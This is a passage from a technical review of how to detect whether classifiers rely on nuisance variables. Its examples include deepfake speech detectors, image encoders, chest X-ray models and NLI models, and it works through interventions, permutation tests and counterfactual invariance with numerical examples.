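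s = μ + d·y + β_pos·Δ_pos + β_neg·Δ_neg + ε.

The two difference variables compare a test recording with the training data. Δ_pos is 1 if either the test recording or the positive training recordings have the change, but not both, and 0 otherwise. Δ_neg is defined the same way for the negative training recordings.

Suppose that the genuine recordings have noise in training and in the test, which is an intensified configuration. A genuine test recording matches the genuine training data and differs from the artificial training data, so Δ_pos = 0 and Δ_neg = 1. For an artificial test recording, which is clean, the values are reversed. The mean scores are

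- genuine: μ + d + β_neg
- artificial: μ + β_pos,

and the class gap is d + β_neg − β_pos. A recording unlike the artificial training data should look more genuine, so β_neg should be positive, and by the same reasoning β_pos should be negative. The researchers assume that the two effects are equally strong and set β_neg = β and β_pos = −β. The class gap is then d + 2β.

In the inverted configuration, the genuine training recordings and the artificial test recordings have noise. The clean genuine test recordings therefore have Δ_pos = 1 and Δ_neg = 0, and the noisy artificial ones have Δ_pos = 0 and Δ_neg = 1. The mean scores are μ + d − β for the genuine test recordings and μ + β for the artificial ones, so the class gap is d − 2β.

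For the older detector and noise, d is 0.120 and β is 0.533. The gap is 0.120 + 2 × 0.533 = 1.186 when the tie is intensified and 0.120 − 2 × 0.533 = −0.946 when it is inverted. A negative gap means that artificial speech scores higher than genuine speech on average, which is why the labels flip. These figures are in standard deviations because the researchers rescaled each configuration's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

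| Older detector | d | β | Gap, intensified | Gap, inverted | Observed EERs, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.287 | 0.513 | 1.313 | −0.739 | 99.99%, 97.85% |
| Noise | 0.120 | 0.533 | 1.186 | −0.946 | 99.98%, 99.99% |
| Loudness | 0.806 | 0.002 | 0.810 | 0.802 | 8.44%, 9.00% |
| Non-speech | 0.243 | 0.341 | 0.925 | −0.439 | 81.67%, 90.53% |
| μ-law | 0.549 | 0.173 | 0.895 | 0.203 | 78.79%, 82.02% |

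Ranking the five changes by the size of β gives the right order, from noise down to loudness, but the predicted gaps are too small. With the published residual variance of 0.771, the normal model turns the two noise gaps into EERs of about 25% and 70%, but the observed EERs are almost 0% and 100%. For μ-law coding, the equation gets the direction wrong. It predicts a positive gap in the inverted configuration, and so an EER below 50%, but the detector's scores were reversed there too.

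This happens because the equation gives both classes the same shift. The test contains nearly nine artificial recordings for each genuine one, so when a configuration's scores have a mean of 0, the genuine mean must lie nearly nine times as far from 0 as the artificial mean, on the other side. The equation fits a single β to both classes, so the estimate falls between a small shift and a very large one. The equation also predicts the same gap for the matched configuration as for the original data, because both difference variables are 0, even though adding noise to every recording tripled the EER.

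A single β hides differences between the classes in what a detector learned, too. In the non-speech experiment, the neural detector's EER was 1.90% when the training set had altered genuine speech and the test had altered artificial speech. It was 27.06% when the roles were exchanged. The detector learned that missing non-speech is a sign of artificial speech, but hardly learned that it is a sign of genuine speech. The regression treats both configurations alike and gives them the same gap, 2.141 − 2 × 0.089 = 1.963. (The printed coefficients match those that Shim and colleagues published for a smaller version of AASIST, so they may not describe the exact detector that produced these EERs.)

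Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that altering artificial speech has more effect than altering genuine speech. The neural detector's results clearly support this for non-speech. But its two inverted EERs are almost equal for noise and MP3 coding, and their order is reversed for μ-law coding.

### Partial ties

Real nuisance variables are rarely present in every member of one class and absent from every member of the other. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore also varied the share of altered recordings in the test set from none to all, separately for each class. In the training set, they altered either all or none of each class's recordings to limit computing time.

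The regression suggests what to expect. Suppose that all the genuine training recordings have noise and none of the artificial ones do, and that a share q of the genuine test recordings and a share r of the artificial ones have noise. The average shift is β(2q − 1) for genuine speech and β(2r − 1) for artificial speech, so the class gap is

d + 2β(q − r).

The gap depends on the difference between the shares of noisy recordings in the two classes, not on the total amount of noise. If 80% of genuine recordings and 30% of artificial ones are noisy, the older detector's gap is 0.120 + 1.066 × 0.5 = 0.653. If half of each class is noisy, the gap is just d, which is 0.120. The EER should therefore be about constant along diagonal lines on a grid of the two shares, q and r. When the training data were biased, the researchers found this diagonal pattern for most of the changes, and it was clearest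 for noise in both detectors.

When the training data were unaltered, the shares of altered recordings in the test data mattered less. The exceptions were MP3 coding, noise, and non-speech removal, where the EER rose steadily with the share of altered genuine recordings, especially for the older detector.

### Telling a shortcut from a harder recording

Almost any detector does worse on a bad telephone line, whether or not it relies on a shortcut. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, set out a way to tell the two causes of failure apart. They draw a causal graph of how a recording comes about, with three kinds of trace in the sound:

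- **intrinsic traces**, which the synthesis method always leaves, such as distortions in the phase of the sound wave
- **pipeline traces**, which come from incidental choices by whoever built the system, such as how much silence it puts before the first word
- **channel effects**, such as telephone coding, which have nothing to do with whether the speech is genuine.

A change in channel effects between training and use is ordinary domain shift. A detector has a confounded shortcut if a pipeline trace is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation still depends on that trace among recordings with the same intrinsic traces. An analyst can check the first condition with statistics on the database. To test the second, Rubio and colleagues alter the pipeline trace and see whether performance drops.

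They consider added silence the cleanest test because silence contains few intrinsic traces. The result of removing a frequency band is ambiguous, since the band may contain a shortcut or legitimate evidence. When they removed everything below 2 kilohertz from both classes, every detector got much worse, which they attributed to lost evidence.

The tested detectors combine a large pretrained speech model with a neural classifier. Some were trained with RawBoost alone, and others with a wider set of distortions that included trimming the non-speech, adding background noise and simulating telephone codecs. The measure is a detection cost, a weighted sum of the miss and false alarm rates at a threshold fixed on the clean test set. The table shows the cost on the ASVspoof 2019 test after adding four seconds of silence to the start of recordings. The last two columns are calculated from the published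 clean costs and relative changes.

| Training data and distortions | Clean cost | Silence added to artificial speech | Silence added to both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2019 data, wider set | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2019 data and ASVspoof 5, wider set | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The first detector's cost rose to about 65 times its original value, which is good evidence that it relied on silence. Adding the newer ASVspoof 5 recordings to the training data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Rubio and colleagues found that those recordings have the same imbalance in non-speech, so the extra data contained the same shortcut.

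They also conclude that the detectors trained with trimming no longer depend on silence at all. Their figures support this for the third detector but not for the fourth, whose cost doubled when both classes received silence and rose to about 0.9 when the padding was noise. The third detector's stability came with a large loss of accuracy, since its clean cost was fifty times that of the first. Because the wider set contains several distortions, the experiment can't show that trimming alone caused the improvement.

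The relative measure also exaggerates some contrasts. On the ASVspoof 2021 recordings, silence on artificial speech raised the first detector's cost by about 0.17, not much less than the 0.25 rise on the 2019 data. Because the clean cost on the 2021 recordings was already 0.302, the relative rise was only 57%, which Rubio and colleagues read as a sharp fall in the effect.

Telephone codecs, by contrast, raised the relative cost of the first and third detectors by similar amounts (0.81 and 0.68), and GSM, an older mobile phone codec, was among the most damaging. A channel effect that hurts both detectors about equally looks like domain shift. The two detectors' starting costs also differ on the 2021 data (0.302 and 0.442), but by much less than on the 2019 data.

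### JPEG settings and cameras

The same kind of experiment works for pictures, and the experimenter can choose how strongly the nuisance variable is linked to the label. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that the similarity that large vision models assign to two pictures depends partly on how they were compressed or which camera took them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from.

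The researchers used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 22 JPEG settings, which combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour. They randomly assigned one setting to each class. They re-saved every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise, and trained a standard network on each version of the training set. At p = 0 the setting is unrelated to the class, and at p = 100% the class determines the setting.

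As p rose, accuracy rose on test images re-saved by the same rule and fell on the original test images. The drop was negligible for weak ties but serious for strong ones. The network's internal representation also carried more information about the JPEG setting, resizing, camera make and lens aperture, although the researchers had tied none of the last three to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general.

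A network trained on the control at p = 0 carried less information about JPEG settings than one trained on unaltered ImageNet, so compression and class must be related in the original images, which creates a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues measured this association at only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). To see whether it matters, they classified each test image by its most similar labelled images in two runs. In one run, the labelled images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and in the other, those of the wrong classes did. For a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, accuracy differed between the runs by 2.7 percentage points, and by 4.2 points in the same test for resizing. Adding colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur to the training images cut these differences to 1.4 and 1.8 points, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points.

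One experiment on camera settings changed which images went into the training set and left the pixels alone. It used three subsets of 6.4 million images, drawn from a larger collection of captioned web images, in which the association between caption topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166. With a stronger association, the type of camera interfered more with matching images by content, and the network was worse at recognising objects. This method avoids artificial edits, but selecting images by topic and camera may change other properties of the collection.

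### Generated counterfactual images

Adding noise to a recording is simple, but no filter can show how a patient's X-ray would have looked on another scanner. Researchers have begun to use generative models for this. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models (2026)* trains one on chest X-rays with the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. To make a counterfactual, the model:

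1. infers a set of hidden variables that describe everything else about the particular image
2. replaces the scanner type or sex with another value
3. generates the image again from the same hidden variables.

An analyst then gives both versions to the classifier and compares its outputs.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models (2026)* changes the view of X-rays to test a classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The classifier was trained on data in which the view was correlated with the diagnosis. Changing the view reveals whether the classifier relies on it, even without an unbiased test set. Under the strongest bias, the measure of reliance on the view was 0.593. When the researchers also trained on X-rays with the view changed, the measure was 0.115. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis did not keep the measure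 near its unbiased level, and neither did the usual cropping and rotation.

Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, changed the classifier's activations instead of the image. They used brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had Parkinson's disease. When a generative model removed the information about the site from the classifier's second-to-last layer, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing the information about sex changed it by 0.004. They conclude that the classifier used the site as a shortcut, but not sex. If the removal also erased some evidence of the disease, the drop would overstate how much the classifier relied on the site.

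All these methods require the generative model to change one attribute and nothing else. The model learns what a scanner does to an image from data in which scanner type may be related to patient characteristics, so it needs assumptions about what causes what. For example, the stress-testing paper assumes that there is no causal link between scanner type and sex. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* acknowledges that an assumption common to most such methods is probably violated in real data, but argues that the images may still be useful.

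### What limits a deliberate change

When the labels, files and training procedure stay the same, a large difference in scores must come from the change itself. This is a stronger conclusion than a regression on untouched data allows, but it applies only to the change the experimenter made. An EER of 0% with planted noise shows that this kind of detector learns to use noise when noise reveals the label. It doesn't show that a detector trained on the original database uses noise. Showing that requires changing only the test data.

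An intervention may also change more than the intended variable. MP3 coding removes some sounds and distorts others, and a detector could respond to either. Replacing non-speech with zeros removes background noise but also creates perfect digital silence, which microphones hardly ever record. Rubio and colleagues' four seconds of silence are much longer than the pauses in the training data, so the test measures a detector's response to an extreme case. A smaller change might have a much smaller effect.

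Sahidullah and colleagues made one change at a time, but a real recording combines a microphone, a room, background noise and a codec. Two changes that are harmless separately might matter together, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five changes, each present or absent in each of four subsets, give about a million configurations.

These tests also cover only the variables that someone thinks to change, so a detector that passes all five may still rely on another variable. Sahidullah and colleagues used their knowledge of speech to choose what to change, and point out that other fields need other choices, such as backgrounds for object recognition or synonyms and typing errors for text.

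Some variables can't be changed. Sahidullah and colleagues made no interventions in their work on speaker verification because they couldn't alter a speaker's gender or country, or the video a clip came from. In such cases an evaluator can rearrange the data instead. For example, a music classifier appears to perform better when the same artists are in both the training and test sets. Algarra et al. (2019) call the remedy filtered partitioning, which means dividing the collection so that no artist is in both sets.

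## When does dependence on a nuisance variable mean that the classifier uses it?

Changing a nuisance variable on purpose shows whether a classifier responds to it, but nobody can change a speaker's country, and a generated X-ray may differ from the original in more than the scanner. Without an intervention, an analyst has only the scores, the labels and the metadata. Three claims about a nuisance variable are then easy to confuse:

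- The input encodes it, meaning that someone could predict the variable from the input.
- The scores are associated with it, meaning that inputs with different values tend to get different scores.
- The classifier uses it, meaning that an input's score would change if the variable changed and everything else stayed the same.

If the input doesn't encode a variable, a classifier that sees only the input can't use that variable, and its scores can't be associated with it. But an input can encode a variable that the classifier doesn't use and that its scores aren't associated with. Detectors A and B from the hum example receive the same recordings, so the hum is equally easy to find in the input of both, but only B uses it. Association and use can also each occur without the other.

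### Sicker patients on portable machines

Patients who need a portable X-ray machine are probably sicker than other patients. Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 pneumonia patients on a portable machine and 100 on a standard one, and 80 of the portable group and 30 of the standard group have severe pneumonia. A severity classifier gives severe cases a score of 0.8 and mild ones 0.5, whatever the machine. A machine-sensitive classifier gives the same scores but adds 0.15 to the score of every image from the standard machine.

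| Mean score of the pneumonia patients | Portable machine | Standard machine |
|---|---|---|
| Severity classifier | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Machine-sensitive classifier | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The severity classifier's scores are associated with the machine even when all the patients have pneumonia. A regression of these scores on the machine gives a coefficient of 0.15, but moving a patient to the other machine would not change the score. For the machine-sensitive classifier, the coefficient is 0, but moving any patient to the other machine would change the score by 0.15.

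If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could compare the scores of severe cases across the two machines. The severity classifier gives these cases 0.8 on both machines, while the machine-sensitive classifier gives them 0.8 on one and 0.95 on the other. This comparison is difficult because the analyst must know that severity matters and have it in the metadata.

### Independence within each class

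Most tests for reliance on a nuisance variable hold only the label fixed. Write s for the score, z for the nuisance variable and y for the label. The score is conditionally independent of z given y if

P(s, z | y) = P(s | y) · P(z | y).

In words, among items with the same label, knowing z doesn't help to predict the score.

Spisak (2022) explains in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* why the label has to be held fixed. If z is associated with the label, even a classifier that does not use z will give scores that are associated with z. Detector A gives a positive result for 82% of the recordings with the hum and 18% of those without it, because most recordings with the hum are positives. Among the positives alone, it is right 90% of the time with or without the hum.

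Spisak proposes two tests. The null hypothesis of the partial confounder test is that the predictions are independent of the nuisance variable given the label. The null hypothesis of the full confounder test is that the predictions are independent of the label given the nuisance variable, which would mean that the predictions carry no information about the label beyond what the nuisance variable provides.

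| Null hypothesis | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test: no link with the hum among items with the same label | True | False |
| Full test: no link with the label among items with the same hum | False | True |

A small p-value is therefore a bad sign in the partial test and a good sign in the full test. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank brain scans, applies both tests and interprets them this way. A small p-value in the full test is only weak reassurance, because a classifier that took most of its information from the hum and a little from the voice would also get one. Spisak considers the partial test more useful.

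### The permutation procedure

To run the partial test, an analyst needs to know how strong the association between scores and z would be if it came only through the label. Shuffling the z values at random doesn't answer this, because it also destroys the link between z and the label, and detector A would then look guilty. Spisak adapted a method by Berrett and colleagues that keeps this link:

1. Run the trained classifier on the test items and list the label, score and z value of each. The classifier doesn't have to be retrained.
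2. Compute R² between the scores and z, the share of the variation in one that the other explains.
3. Model how z is distributed for each value of the label. If z is a category, such as a hospital, use multinomial logistic regression. If it is a number, fit a smooth curve and treat the deviations from it as normal.
4. Pair up the items at random and decide for each pair, also at random, whether to swap their z values. For items i and j, the odds of a swap are q(z_j | y_i) · q(z_i | y_j) / [q(z_i | y_i) · q(z_j | y_j)], where q is the distribution from step 3. Repeat with new pairs, by default 50 times. The result is a shuffled copy of z that keeps its relation to the label but has no other link to the scores.
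5. Make many such copies, by default 1,000, and compute R² between the scores and each copy.
6. The p-value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as the original one.

Suppose that 60% of the positives and 20% of the negatives had a portable X-ray. Two patients with the same label swap recorded machines with even odds. A positive on the portable machine and a negative on the standard one swap with odds of (0.4 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.8), or 1 to 6, because the swap would make a less likely pair. When the label has only two values, an analyst can run the same kind of test more simply by shuffling z within each class.

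Every test of conditional independence has to make some assumption, because Shah and Peters proved that no such test can both limit false positives and detect real dependence for every possible distribution. Spisak's test needs a good model of z given the label but assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores, which is often irregular. In simulations, it kept false positives near 5% unless the data were extremely far from normal. Partial rank correlation, a common alternative, produced too many false positives even when the data departed slightly from normal. With 1,000 items, Spisak's test nearly always detected a variable that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 items, the variable had to explain about 12% to be detected in 75% to 98% of runs.

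Spisak applied the test to two models based on brain scans. One predicted the intelligence test scores of 999 people, and the other predicted which of 866 people had an autism diagnosis. Spisak also tried two ways of removing the nuisance variable from the scan data beforehand, regression and a method called COMBAT.

| Prediction and nuisance variable | R² between nuisance and uncorrected predictions | p, uncorrected | p, regression | p, COMBAT |
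|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, batch of scans | 0.071 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence, age group | 0.034 | < 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | 0.169 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism, head motion | 0.111 | < 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The uncorrected autism model's predictions were more closely related to the imaging centre (R² of 0.169) than to the diagnosis (0.126), although the centre and the diagnosis were barely related to each other (0.019). COMBAT reduced the predictions' link with the centre but didn't remove it, which a researcher would miss without measuring the link again after the correction. Both corrections for the centre raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, while correcting for head motion lowered it slightly, to about 0.70.

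A classifier can fail the partial test even when the nuisance variable does not affect its scores. The severity classifier would fail with enough patients, although the machine does not affect its scores. Spisak's description of the test as a check on whether the path from the nuisance variable through the input to the prediction is blocked is therefore too strong. The age result for intelligence has a similar innocent explanation. A test score is a noisy measure of ability, so if ability varies with age, a model that recovered each person's ability perfectly would still give different average predictions to younger and older people with the same test score.

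### Does the label cause the input?

The definition of use given above has a formal version. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if the variable had had the value z. They prove that an invariant classifier must satisfy certain independences, and that these depend on the direction of cause and effect.

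If the label causes the input, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, the scores of an invariant classifier are independent of z within each class. Spisak's partial test checks for this independence. If the input causes the label, as an essay causes its grade, the scores are independent of z over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each class. This second result holds even if z and the label have a common cause, but it assumes that the data were not selected on the basis of both.

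An invented example shows how the wrong test can mislead. Two schools each have 300 essays, 100 good, 100 middling and 100 weak. At the first school, pupils type their essays, and a lenient teacher passes the good and middling ones. At the second, pupils write by hand, and a strict teacher passes only the good ones. A sound classifier scores good essays 1, middling essays 0.5 and weak essays 0. A copying classifier has learned to reproduce the teachers' grades, so it passes a middling essay only if the essay is typed.

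| Mean score | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier, all essays | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sound classifier, essays that passed | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Copying classifier, all essays | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Copying classifier, essays that passed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within the passing essays, the sound classifier's scores depend on the handwriting, because a handwritten essay had to be good to pass. The partial confounder test would therefore wrongly flag the sound classifier as using the handwriting. It would not flag the copying classifier, whose scores are constant within each grade, even though typing up a handwritten middling essay would change that classifier's output from fail to pass. Comparing the means over all essays gives the right result for both classifiers. For X-rays and recordings the reverse is true, and comparing the means over all items wrongly flags detector A.

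The mistake also matters in training, where developers can add a penalty that pushes a model towards one of these independences. Veitch and colleagues found that the penalty meant for the wrong causal direction made a model more sensitive to changes in the nuisance variable.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes software for making models robust to changes in where data come from, uses the theorem to show why independence within each class is useful. If the scores depend only on the label, the overall distribution of scores depends only on how the classifier scores each class and how common each class is. A change in which hospital supplies the sick patients then has no effect on the miss rate or the false alarm rate. This is why detector A kept its 10% error rate when the link between hum and label vanished and when it reversed. The severity classifier, by contrast, misses 20% of the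 pneumonia patients on the portable machine and 70% of those on the standard one at a threshold of 0.6. At a hospital where a larger share of the pneumonia patients are well enough for the standard machine, its overall miss rate will be higher, even though it ignores the machine.

### What to hold fixed, and what a passed test leaves open

The theorem covers X-rays only if the machine is related to the rest of the image through the diagnosis alone. Severity violates this assumption because it affects both the choice of machine and the image. The more general rule in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) is that an invariant classifier's scores must be independent of z given any valid adjustment set. A set of variables is valid if holding them fixed leaves no association between z and the score except the effect of z itself. For the portable machine, the label and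 severity together form a valid set, but the label alone does not. For the essays, no variable needs to be held fixed, and holding the grade fixed creates a false association.

An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of how the data came about to choose a test, and a table of scores doesn't contain that information. If the test is the right one, failing it shows that the classifier is not invariant, but passing it shows much less. Fawkes and Evans consider a yes/no output and a yes/no nuisance variable z. Suppose that half of the inputs get a "yes" at each value of z, so the output is independent of z. The same data could come from a classifier that never responds to z, or from one that switches its answer on every input when z changes, half from no to yes and half from yes to no.

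Such cancellation is plausible. A speech detector might give noisy recordings higher scores when the speaker is a woman and lower scores, by the same amount, when the speaker is a man. With equal numbers of women and men, noisy and clean recordings would have the same average score. An analyst who also recorded the speaker's gender would find the effect by comparing noisy and clean recordings within each gender.

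Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often an output would stay the same if z changed, though the share of positive outputs can. By their formula, if 90% of outputs are negative at each value of z, at least 80% of outputs must stay the same when z changes. They also show that exactly invariant models are a vanishingly small fraction of the discrete models that satisfy the independences. This is weaker evidence about real classifiers than it seems, because a classifier that almost ignores z still counts as non-invariant, and the fraction of possible models that are invariant doesn't show which models training tends to produce.

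### What a model encodes and what it uses

Researchers can also freeze a trained network and fit a small new model to predict the nuisance variable from the network's internal representation. If the new model predicts it well, the network encodes the variable. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is not enough to show that the classifier uses the variable, and offers an alternative.

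Networks trained to find pleural effusion in chest X-rays also encoded some information about the patient's age, although they were not trained to predict it. Predicting age from a network's representation gave an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

To test whether this information did harm, they varied how much of it the network encoded. They added a second output that predicted age and scaled its influence on training. A positive scale trains the network to encode age, and a negative one trains it to remove that information. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 scales. For each model they measured the error in predicting age and the unfairness, meaning how strongly its hit and false alarm rates varied with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, the ones that encode less of it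 should be fairer, so the rank correlation between age error and unfairness should be negative.

| Training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (patients with effusion 3 years older on average) | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased (11 years older) | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The pattern follows the bias in the data, as it should if the method works. Measuring only how well the models encode age would not have revealed this. Among models with similar encoding (an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

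Brown and colleagues also tested a network that recognises skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. But the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the cause. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the correlation is nearly as large as the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. A strong shortcut is unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

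This procedure changes the training rather than the input, so its result describes networks with the same design and data. It doesn't show how one finished classifier would respond to an older patient. Removing the age information also lowered overall accuracy on the X-rays, so the scaling may have removed some evidence of disease.

### A known dependence on sex

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tested their methods on classifiers that use a variable in a known way. They took a network that detects pleural effusion and added a fixed amount to the log-odds of disease for every woman. This doesn't change the ranking of patients of the same sex, so the AUC within each sex is the same for any amount, and the covariate-adjusted AUC would also miss the dependence. A test of independence between score and sex within each class could detect it, because women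 now score higher than men with the same diagnosis.

They then used a generative model to produce 16 versions of each test image, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages, and averaged the loss (a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes) over the versions.

| Amount added for women | Loss on the original images | Average loss on the generated versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
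| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |

The ordinary loss barely moved after the first two changes, and it fell slightly between 0.5 and 1. The loss on the generated versions rose every time. However, even the unaltered network had a much higher loss on the generated images than on the originals. These figures can't show whether that is because the network depends on age and sex or because the generated images are imperfect. Ibrahim and colleagues advise also checking the generator and testing on outside data.

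### Association and intervention in text

Two studies from 2026 compare association with intervention directly. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, examines benchmarks in which a system should judge a question or claim against a piece of evidence, and in which simple rules, not people, may have produced the labels. Shao calculates two numbers:

- the metadata score, which is the accuracy of a rule that sees only metadata, divided by the accuracy of the full system
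- the evidence effect, which is the full system's accuracy minus its accuracy after each item receives another item's evidence, with the question and label unchanged.

On a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the metadata score was 0.643 and the evidence effect was zero. The system ignored the evidence entirely, but someone who looked only at the metadata score might have been moderately reassured, because the metadata rule was much less accurate than the full system. Shao built this case as a counterexample to show that the two measures can disagree, and found no natural benchmark like it, so it is not evidence that they often do. The score of 0.643 is also hard to interpret, because it fell to 0.03 when Shao corrected both accuracies for the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

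An intervention can also mislead, as results on real benchmarks show. In SNLI, the task is to say whether the first sentence of a pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Swapping the first sentences barely changed the accuracy of a simple word-counting classifier (an effect of −0.010), but the effect was between 0.26 and 0.37 for four pretrained language models. The simple classifier was too weak to use the first sentence, so its result did not show whether the benchmark rewards using it. On FEVER, which asks whether a text supports a claim, the effect was 0.13 for the simple classifier and 0.63 to 0.68 for the language models. On a version of HotpotQA rebuilt from real data, the effect stayed near zero even for the language models Shao tried, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a system could do well by always giving that label.

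*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a way to look for shortcuts in text without deciding in advance what they might be. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers keep the patterns that are associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, this left 10 of 625 proposals.

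They next checked whether the predictions of two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, followed the patterns. For each pattern, they took sentence pairs whose correct label differed from the one the pattern suggests, and compared how often a model predicted the suggested label when the pattern was present and when it was absent. By this test, all ten patterns were associated with both models' predictions.

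They then had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked that the relation had not changed. They counted a model as using a pattern if removing it lowered the probability of the label the pattern suggested by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa.

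The pattern that failed for both models was the one ranked first in the data. It holds when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. That is correct in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because they had only 27 usable pairs and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The models may well use the pattern, since removing it lowered the probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that BERT did use.

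A clearer example is the pattern that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from the same data, and the predictions of both were associated with this pattern. In a test on the same 78 edited pairs, removing the pattern clearly lowered BERT's probability of a contradiction (p = 0.0025) but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's (p = 0.91).

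The edits are imperfect interventions. In a check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept their correct label. When several patterns occurred in one pair, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect of any single pattern may be too large.

An intervention can also make a variable look less important than it is. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure with BERT on film reviews, using lists of words such as "excellent" and "stupid" as the patterns. These words were strongly associated with the label, but removing them while preserving the reviewer's opinion had almost no effect, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as used. The researchers expected this because such words express the opinion that the label records, and BERT could still classify the review from the remaining text. A nuisance variable can likewise leave several traces. The hospital can be identified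 from the metal token and from many other regions of an X-ray, so a classifier that relies on the hospital might give the same score after someone erases the token.

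## What does a regression on scores miss?

Matching different-speaker pairs on both gender and country raises a speaker-verification system's equal error rate (EER) from 0.69% to 2.63%, but the effect looks small in a regression on the scores. There, each match raises the average score by about 0.01, against a gap of 0.534 between the classes. Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that gender and country affect the system less than a shared recording does.

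### Average scores and errors

Sahidullah and colleagues did not convert their coefficients into error rates, but anyone can do so with the normal model. For same-speaker clips from different videos, tested against pairs of people with neither gender nor country in common, the means of 0.562 and 0.008 and the standard deviation of 0.111 give a predicted EER of

Φ(−(0.562 − 0.008)/(2 × 0.111)) = Φ(−2.50) = 0.63%.

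The observed figures in the table are the paper's measurements. The predictions come from repeating this calculation for each kind of test list and do not appear in the paper.

| Different-speaker pairs | Different videos, predicted | Different videos, observed | One video, predicted | One video, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other gender, other country | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Other gender, same country | 0.72% | 0.83% | 0.07% | 0.13% |
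| Same gender, other country | 0.71% | 1.59% | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Same gender, same country | 0.81% | 2.63% | 0.07% | 0.39% |

For clips from different videos, the predicted EER is close to the observed EER when the speakers differ in gender. When they share both gender and country, the observed EER is more than three times the prediction.

A regression coefficient describes a change in the mean score, but when error rates are low, the errors come from the tails of the score distributions. At an EER of 1%, the false alarms are the highest-scoring 1% of different-speaker pairs, and the mean of all the pairs is a poor guide to their scores. Suppose that 14 of every 15 pairs with matching gender and country score as if nothing matched, and that the fifteenth combines two voices that sound alike and scores 0.3 higher. The mean rises by 0.3/15 = 0.02, the sum of the two published coefficients.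 If every pair's score rose by 0.02, the EER would go from 0.63% to 0.81%. If the whole rise came from one pair in 15, the EER would go to about 2.6%.

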